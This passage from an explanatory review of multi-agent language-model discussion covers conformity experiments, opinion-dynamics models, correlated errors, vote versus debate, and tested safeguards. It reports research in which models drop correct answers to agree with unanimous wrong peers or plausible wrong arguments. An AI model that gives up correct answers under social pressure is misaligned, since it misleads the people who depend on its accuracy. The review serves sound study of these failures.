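When a model adopts a peer's answer, it may be responding to the peer or simply to text that contains an answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tried to separate these effects by removing the peer. Six small open models answered a question, read a short inserted text and answered again. The table shows how often they abandoned a correct answer.

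| Inserted text | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| A wrong answer stated six times, with no speaker | 66.5 |
| The same wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4 |
| The same wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4 |
| The right answer stated six times, with no speaker | 25.7 |

Most of the effect occurred without a speaker, and adding six ordinary people slightly reduced it. The 24 answers lost to bare answers in the worked example therefore might not reflect deference to peers at all. Hu and Qu recommend measuring the effect of the text alone and counting only the increase above it as social.

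The last row suggests that disruption also causes some of the changes, because models abandoned a quarter of their right answers after reading text that supported those answers. An assertion without a speaker isn't entirely neutral either, since a model may take "The answer is B" for an answer key or an instruction, which could be more persuasive than a stranger's opinion. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may react differently.

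The apparent source of a text matters in some settings. Batra and colleagues found that identical text had a substantially different influence on an agent when they presented it as the agent's own instead of another agent's.

Tests of whether a peer's reasons persuade a model need a similar control, because text that looks like an argument may persuade without containing one. Hao and colleagues gave a model one peer with a fixed wrong answer and varied the text that accompanied it. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.8% of cases when the peer merely insisted that it was correct, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that didn't address the question, and 87.0% when it gave a plausible wrong argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 23.8%, 11.8% and 37.2%, so generic text made that model less likely to follow the peer than insistence alone.

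The rates are high because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. The plausible arguments were also about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, so length may account for some of the last increase. Still, the comparison partly answers the question Ko and colleagues left open about long arguments, because it shows that generic text can be enough to sway one model and not another.

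One can also remove the peer's answer and keep the reasons. Batra and colleagues did this and checked whether the separate effects of the answer and the reasons added up to the effect of the full message, which tests the assumption behind the subtraction. Overall, reasons had more influence than bare answers, though their relative influence varied between models.

They also made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answer changes in debate were present before the agent wrote any reasoning, compared with 22.3% of the changes made when it worked alone. An agent may therefore change its answer before it writes its explanation for the change, which is a reason for caution about studies that infer motives from transcripts.

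### Judging the discussion as well as the answer

Many discussions have no right answer to score against. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (ICML, 2026), Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues propose measuring how agents reach a decision as well as what they decide. Their agents played residents discussing city planning, politicians debating policy, and problem-solvers with different roles answering MMLU-Pro questions.

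Four measures describe the process. Engagement is how much agents change their positions, weighted by the quality of their reasoning. Responsiveness is how often they move towards the rest of the group. Balance is low if most of the convergence happens in a single round or if disagreement keeps rising and falling. Influence asymmetry measures dominance. An agent gains influence whenever another agent moves closer to its previous position, and the measure then compares the agents' shares of all the influence:

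asymmetry = 1 − H ÷ ln(number of agents)

H is the entropy of the shares, the sum of −p × ln(p) over all agents, where p is an agent's share of the influence. The asymmetry is 0 if three agents have equal shares and 1 if one agent has all the influence. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give an asymmetry of 1 − 0.64 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.42.

The researchers checked these measures by causing specific failures. When they told one agent to act as a dictator, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83%, while the other three fell by 26% to 34%. When they forced an early consensus, balance fell by 76% and the others by at most 33%. The measures therefore respond most to the failures they are meant to detect, at least when those failures are severe.

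Pitre and colleagues also asked people to choose the better of two discussions. The four measures combined matched people's choices 70% to 75% of the time, whereas the presence of a consensus matched them 51% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance. However, Pitre and colleagues had told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which partly explains the agreement with the combined measures.

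Process scores were also linked to accuracy. When most agents started out wrong, 74% of discussions with high process scores ended with the right answer, compared with 40% of those with low scores. This difference should also be interpreted cautiously, because a group can recover from a wrong majority only if agents change their answers, and changing answers raises the engagement score.

More seriously, these measures record who moved towards whom, but not why. If two agents independently realise that a third was right, the third gets credit for influencing them. A fact that settles a question at once also produces low balance. In the museum example, if everyone switched to Thursday in the same round after learning that Wednesday had no loading crew, the switch would look like premature convergence.

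Changing a message and rerunning the discussion gives better evidence of cause. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers (2026)* does this for one message and one reader, keeping the task and the earlier conversation fixed. *Causal Agent Replay (2026)* regenerates one step of a run and measures how the final outcome changes. In the museum's dominance cascade, an experimenter could replace A's endorsement of Monday with A's private answer, Tuesday, and run C's turn many times. If C chose Monday less often, part of B's influence on C must have passed through A.

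### Influence as a set of weights

Opinion-dynamics models offer a way to estimate influence from the whole course of a discussion. They represent each opinion as a number, such as the probability that a bridge is open. In the DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the current ones:

xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

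Here xᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and include the weight it gives itself.

Suppose A puts the probability that the bridge is open at 90%, and B and C put it at 30%. All three, including A, give A a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. After one round, every agent's opinion is

0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 30 = 66%

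An equally weighted average would have been 50%, so A has pulled the group up by 16 points. Further rounds change nothing because everyone now agrees.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which appeared earlier in a simple form with equal weights, adds a pull towards each agent's initial opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ × [wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + (1 − sᵢ) × xᵢ(0)

If all three agents have a susceptibility, s, of 0.5, A settles at 0.5 × 66 + 0.5 × 90 = 78%, and B and C settle at 48%. The group's average is 58%. A's initial opinion now accounts for about 47% of that average, less than its weight of 0.6, because B and C partly keep their own views.

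Stubbornness can matter more than weight. If A never moves from 90% and B and C have a susceptibility of 1, B and C will eventually reach 90% too, even if they give A a weight of only 0.1. A lower weight only slows the change. A good measure of dominance is therefore the share of the final opinion that comes from each agent's initial opinion, since it accounts for both weight and stubbornness.

Researchers estimate these shares by recording every agent's opinion in every round and finding the weights and susceptibilities that best reproduce the record. Bause and colleagues did this for groups of five agents over five rounds. A few agents usually dominated the outcome, and stubborn agents tended to have the most influence. A statistical model could identify the most influential agent with about 90% accuracy from the agents' starting beliefs and related measures. An agent's confidence relative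 to the others predicted its influence better than its confidence alone.

Fitted weights can't separate the influence of agents that start with the same opinion. In the bridge example, B and C both start at 30%, so the data give only their combined weight. This problem is common because copies of one model often start with similar opinions. A large weight also doesn't show that an agent dominated for a bad reason, since the agent may have had the decisive fact. Reversing the speaking order would at least show whether the influence came from the agent or from its place in that order.

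### Where agents depart from averaging

Real groups often deviate from these equations. Bause and colleagues found that agents regularly reached full consensus, although the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts this only under special conditions, such as little or no stubbornness. Other studies have found that groups can agree at the predicted speed but on the wrong opinion, or end up more confident than any member was at the start.

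Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Prompts told the agents how much weight to give themselves and their neighbours. In the DeGroot model, the time it takes for disagreement to halve is

ln 2 ÷ (−ln |λ₂|)

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, a number between 0 and 1 in size that is larger when opinions mix slowly. A value of 0.8 gives about three rounds. The observed times matched the formula closely.

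When Yazici and colleagues sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, the DeGroot model predicted the right category 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups tended to turn against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side. A shared tendency among the agents explains the final opinions better than a failure to follow the weights in their prompts. The agents may not have followed those weights exactly, but the model's accurate predictions of speed suggest that the weights had some effect.

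*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* describes a different departure from both models, in which agents become surer of an answer than any agent was at the start. Neither model allows this, because an average can't be higher than the highest opinion that went into it. In one discussion among three Llama 3.1 70B agents diagnosing a disease, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting estimate. Llama agents exceeded the initial range by more than 0.1 in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

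The paper attributes this to a hidden anchor in each agent, an internal belief that keeps pulling on the agent's stated opinion. Adding this anchor to the equations improved the fit for all three models, but extra adjustable numbers nearly always do that. On runs not used for fitting, it clearly helped only for Llama, where the equations explained 44% of the variation in the agents' changes instead of about 5%. For gpt-oss-20b, the anchor made predictions much worse.

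Confidence can rise even if no agent has a hidden belief. Suppose two agents start with even prior odds, and independent evidence makes each 60% sure of the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Each agent's odds are 1.5, so the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. Averaging would leave both agents at 60%. An agent might also become more confident by reconsidering alone. *Network Topology Does Not Matter (2026)* includes a control for this, in which the model reconsiders its estimate without a message from a peer.

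### Starting the same group from different opinions

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tests for a shared tendency by giving groups different starting opinions and comparing where they end up. If the final average rises one point for every point added to the initial average, the slope is 1 and the agents are averaging their opinions. A slope of 0 means the groups finish in the same place wherever they start, so the model's own belief has determined the outcome.

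One question was how much of the Earth's surface is water (about 71%). The slope was close to 0 for Qwen3.7-max, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whose groups moved towards the true figure from above and below. It was about 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged the opinions they had received. On debatable topics such as remote work, all four models in the comparison averaged the opinions. A shared tendency isn't necessarily a fault, since agents that know a fact should return to it. But when they do, their agreement isn't evidence that discussion produced the answer.

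Yang also measured one-to-one influence by changing a neighbour's stated opinion and seeing how far the agent's own opinion moved. A 10-point change moved DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.5. On both models, an impersonal number had nearly the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, which fits Hu and Qu's finding that much apparent conformity occurs even without a speaker.

These one-to-one measurements didn't predict what happened in groups. When six agents discussed a topic in free text, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged, although these models had moved least in the one-to-one test. DeepSeek groups stayed divided. A measure of how far an agent moved towards a whole group's written views did predict convergence. Across 16 models, it had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread of opinion. Yang concludes that researchers should measure influence in the kind of discussion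 they want to explain.

### When models read the transcripts

Human readers can't label thousands of discussions, so researchers often use another model to do it. Yazici and colleagues used one to turn messages into opinion scores, and Pitre and colleagues used one to rate reasoning. This can introduce errors. When Pitre and colleagues used a model to judge whole discussions, its judgments matched people's preferences only 56% to 63% of the time. A model that is shown the outcome may also label conduct as bad because the result was bad, as could have happened in the hospital experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues. Researchers can reduce these risks by hiding the outcome from the model and having people check a sample of the labels.

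The table matches each dynamic to a suitable measure and control.

| Dynamic | Measure | Control | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary expertise | Synergy gap, information decomposition | One agent with all the facts, and equal computation without discussion | Extra attempts can look like pooled knowledge |
| Shared tendency | Agreement among private answers | Different starting opinions | It looks like consensus |
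| Second thoughts | Self-revision baseline | Neutral wording and several repeats | The rate changes with the prompt |
| Conformity | Switches to a peer's bare answer that don't occur alone | The same text without a speaker | Following peers may be reasonable |
| Persuasion | Further switches after adding reasons | Text of equal length with no argument | Wrong arguments also persuade |
| First-speaker advantage | Influence share | Mirrored speaking orders | Later speakers may also face a majority |
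| Dominance cascade | Concentration of influence on the final opinion | Changing one message and rerunning the rest | A well-informed agent also has great influence |
| Early lead in a population | Divergence and unpredictability | Independent and parallel worlds | Similar tastes look like copying |
| Groupthink | Doubts that agents hold privately but never discuss | Private questions before and after discussion | A model coding the transcript may take stated reasons at face value or judge by the outcome |

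## Is it better to vote or to discuss, and which safeguards work?

Agents that run on the same model and have the same information usually do at least as well by voting on their first answers as by discussing them. Discussion helps more when agents hold different facts, differ in ability or can check one another's arguments. Researchers have tested most of the obvious safeguards on models. Some safeguards produce large gains, but the gains depend heavily on the task, and making agents more stubborn also makes them reject good corrections.

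### Why voting is the standard to beat

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If five agents each have a 60% chance of choosing the right answer from two options, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 101 such agents, the probability rises to about 98%, an effect described by Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). To justify its extra computation, a discussion among the five agents has to beat the vote's 68%, rather than a single agent's 60%.

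Voting lowers accuracy if agents are usually wrong. If each agent is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. When there are many possible answers, however, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered (*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, 2026). As more answers are collected from a single model, the vote's accuracy levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right.

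Correlated errors shrink the gain. Suppose that on 40% of questions the five agents all give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, and that they answer independently on the rest. The majority is then right

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 68% ≈ 65%

of the time, so the advantage over a single agent falls from eight points to five. The correlation between two agents' errors in this example is 0.4. The same correlation can do more damage if it arises differently. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a model in which some questions are harder than others for every agent, and for these five agents it gives about 62%.

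That paper studied stock predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and the majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

If two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

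Voting can therefore discard correct answers that some models in the group gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of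 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A vote, or any other method that picks one of the members' answers, can't succeed when every member is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of them failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Some of those 17 may have faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong. A discussion can succeed even when every member starts out wrong, because it can produce an answer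 that no member started with, as in the museum example.

### When discussion changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next round equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is also a martingale, since each bet can raise or lower it but the average over all possible outcomes stays the same.

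In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose five copies of a model discuss a question, and each starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so an agent can expect to see three right answers and two wrong ones. Adding these to its weights gives 6 and 4, which leaves its chance of being right at 60%. If all five answers are right, the chance rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it drops to 30%, but averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, it stays at 60%.

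The result depends on two assumptions:

- Agents only count answers. They ignore the reasons, give every agent's answer the same weight, and are no more likely to be persuaded by a right answer than by a wrong one.
- The agents whose answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical copies that all see one another meet this condition.

The theorem is about a single agent's expected accuracy, so discussion can still make a group's vote less accurate. If each of the five agents has a 60% chance of being right, a vote before discussion is right 68% of the time. If discussion leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged but brings them all to the same answer, the group is right 60% of the time.

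### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues compared a vote on five agents' first answers with votes after simultaneous debates. The table shows average percent accuracy over seven benchmarks for debates in which every agent saw all the others' answers.

| Model | One agent | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 76.9 |
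| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 69.3 | 67.6 | 72.4 |

Voting beat debate with both models, but for Qwen the whole difference comes from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged 73.4% with two rounds of debate and 73.2% with voting. For Llama, voting was still ahead by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

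The arithmetic result also fits the theorem poorly, because debate probably made the individual agents worse at arithmetic. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy over the rounds as "essentially flat", but a single Qwen agent scored 81%, and a vote among five agents could hardly have fallen to 67% if the average had stayed there.

With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, voting and the best form of debate scored within half a point of each other on both benchmarks tested. Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate favour right answers. Letting Qwen 7B agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority raised the two-round debate's average to about 76%, slightly below the plain vote. Locking in each right answer as soon as an agent gave it raised the average above 82%, but this requires the answer key.

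In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having agents reconsider alone, and its accuracy was equal or lower.

### When discussion can do better

The theorem doesn't apply to many groups because they don't meet its assumptions. The clearest case is a hidden profile, where a vote on first answers usually fails because the agents need one another's facts to choose correctly.

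Agents may also differ in ability. In *When Order Matters*, teams of two weak agents and a strong one beat the strong model's solo score of 62.3% in either speaking order. A simple vote would have scored close to the weak model's 41.3%, because the two weak agents were copies of one model with the randomness turned off and would usually have outvoted the strong agent. A harder test would compare debate with a vote among twelve answers from the strong model, since each debate took twelve messages, but the main results don't include this comparison. In Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams, discussion scored twice as high as a plain vote on Humanity's Last Exam.

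Finally, agents may be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and others, which says that a response that strongly fits the right answer makes the next round more accurate. The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how agents respond to what they read.

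*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability directly. The researchers took the reasoning from right and wrong answers, removed every mention of the answers, and matched the texts in length. On both benchmarks, two small models, Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, favoured the right answer more after reading the correct reasoning, so they were responding to the content of the argument, not just counting answers.

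The same paper divides the difference between discussion and voting into three parts:

gain = (minority answers rescued) + (new right answers found) − (right majorities overturned)

Suppose that on 100 questions, most agents are right on 70, only a minority is right on 15, and no agent is right on the other 15. A majority vote gets 70 right. If the agents discuss the questions and correct 6 that only a minority had right and 1 that no agent had right, but switch to a wrong answer on 4 that the majority had right, they get 73 right. Discussion can add little if minorities are rarely right, and it can do worse than voting if agents too often abandon a correct majority answer.

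Zhao and colleagues compared debates among four agents with a vote among 20 answers, using equal computation. Debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6% for Qwen3 4B, compared with 60.1% and 58.2% for OLMo 3 7B. These gains are not very reliable. Most of the Qwen3 4B gain comes from one set of 60 questions on moral scenarios, where the score rose from 30% to 50%.

Designers can also try to make right answers count for more. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer tends to rise if agents weight answers by confidence and confidence is higher for right answers. The second condition is hard to meet, since many of the models described earlier gave their confidence as 100% nearly every time. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that training agents to criticise arguments could have the same effect, provided their criticism favours the truth.

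Conformity can determine the outcome of a discussion. Mansuri and colleagues propose that much of the conflict between studies comes from differences in how often an agent answers correctly on its own and how often it withholds dissent. If so, two experiments that differ in these rates could reach opposite conclusions about discussion and both be correct.

### The price of stubbornness

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured the drawbacks of telling agents to hold firm, which seems an obvious remedy when they give up right answers too easily. They tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading scripted answers from peers.

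Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong one. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers all give the right one. When models had first answered correctly and had no safeguard, they gave in to unanimously wrong peers on 22.8% of broad-knowledge questions, 54.8% of hard science questions and 71.0% of short factual questions.

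Hussain and Nielbo tried six remedies. The table shows how four of them changed resistance and receptivity, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Resistance, broad knowledge | Receptivity, broad knowledge | Resistance, hard science | Receptivity, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Change only for a reason the agent can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
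| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Reason step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The five remedies that called for an immediate answer lay close to a single line, with receptivity falling as resistance rose. The second remedy in the table also lay close to that line, although Hussain and Nielbo had designed it to improve both. An instruction can make an agent trust itself more, but it doesn't help the agent judge whether its peers are right.

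Whether reflection helps depends on how often peers are wrong. In the group of five independent agents at the start, a given agent is the only one right on 1.5% of questions and the only one wrong on 5.2%. Reflection would make that group less accurate, because a lone dissenter is usually the one in error and because reflection lowers receptivity by about twice as many points as it raises resistance. It would make more sense for an agent whose peers may be lying or compromised.

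Reasoning could improve both resistance and receptivity when a model could work out the answer. In mathematics and the physical sciences, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, but it made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing part of the pattern, but a person who knew only their criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. They expect that looking up facts or using tools would also help, because both give an agent evidence that doesn't come from its peers.

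The peers in these tests were scripted and never replied, so the figures may not carry over to a live discussion.

### One lying source among four

Anthropic tested whether agents can learn whom to distrust. In each run, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable. The agent could discover the liar only by noticing contradictions between reports.

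As the liar lied more often, Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally scored closer to an ideal agent that knew whom to trust.

Anthropic's hidden-profile test instead rewards trust, because the group has to believe one member whose facts go against the consensus. No single level of trust therefore works for both tests. Mythos 5 still did best on both, which suggests that a capable model can partly avoid the trade-off by judging each source on its record, although one model is weak evidence. A designer could help weaker models by showing them how often each source has been right, information that most groups of agents lack.

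### Choosing a safeguard

The table compares six safeguards. Because the tasks and measures differ, the sizes of the effects can't be used to rank them.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Effect in tests on models | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on private first answers | Conformity and deference to early speakers | About 3 points more accurate than two rounds of debate | The group can't pool facts |
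| Letting the strongest agent speak first | Weaker agents gaining an early lead | 2.3 points more accurate than speaking last | The designer must know which agent is strongest |
| Assigned dissenter | Premature agreement | From +26 to −58 points on hidden profiles, depending on the model | It can disrupt a group that was doing well |
| Different base models | Shared errors | From 0.9 points fewer to 0.5 points more false claims that both models accept | Weaker members can lower the vote |
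| Prompts to share facts | Overlooked facts | +13 to +23 points for GPT-4.1 on hidden profiles | Longer messages, and impractical with many documents |
| Named responsible agent | Nobody checking the whole | +26.4 points on hospital safety, +1.5 on news | The group depends on one agent's judgement |

**Private first answers** protect a group only if they count towards the decision. In the simultaneous debates in both *Debate or Vote* and the work of Bertalanič and Fortuna, agents began with independent answers and then changed many of them for the worse. A practical compromise is to keep the first answers and use discussion only when they disagree. This saves tokens but does not correct unanimous mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed.

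**Changing the speaking order** takes no extra computation, but it requires knowing which agent is best, as does making a strong last speaker less agreeable. Without that knowledge, a designer could run each discussion in two opposite orders and look more closely at questions where the results differ, though this doubles the computation.

An assigned dissenter seems to help mainly by contributing something useful. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, the devil's advocate added a second wrong answer, and the small gain in resistance to the majority may be due to chance. When a peer instead gave the right answer against a wrong majority, models gave in on 15.3% of broad-knowledge questions, down from 22.8%. They note that Allen and Levine found something similar in people in 1969, when a partner who shared the subject's view reduced conformity on every kind of question, but a more extreme dissenter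 did so only on some.

The scripted devil's advocate couldn't question anyone or follow up an argument, which a live one could do. Li and colleagues used live adversarial agents, but these helped groups of one model and harmed groups of another. Asking a dissenter for missing evidence would be safer than ordering it to disagree, but neither experiment compared the two instructions.

**Different base models** bring less independence than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim. When each model accepts false claims at the same rate p, and r is the correlation between their errors, it is

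p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being wrong (p). Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26, which would lower the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving p to 10% and leaving r at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%, so a more accurate second model can prevent more shared errors than a more different one. In the study's data, with one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, mixed pairs accepted 8.9% of false claims and same-family pairs accepted 9.8%. With another method, the rates were 8.9% for mixed pairs and 8.4% for same-family pairs.

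Choosing members by which questions they get right may work better than choosing them by who made them. Zhao and colleagues made many variants of one model by slightly changing its weights, then picked four that could answer questions the others missed. Over five runs, this raised average accuracy by 1 to 2 points compared with ordinary debate. Chen also found that gains come from combining models that fail on different questions, not from adding more models, but that combinations rarely beat the best single model.

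**Prompting agents to share facts** is worth trying whenever they have read different material. The exchange protocol described earlier works better, but neither method helps much when all the agents have read the same material.

**A named responsible agent** needs a specific duty and the power to act on it. The safety lead in the hospital task had both. A general title may not be enough, since naming a CEO made little difference in Anthropic's game-building trial.
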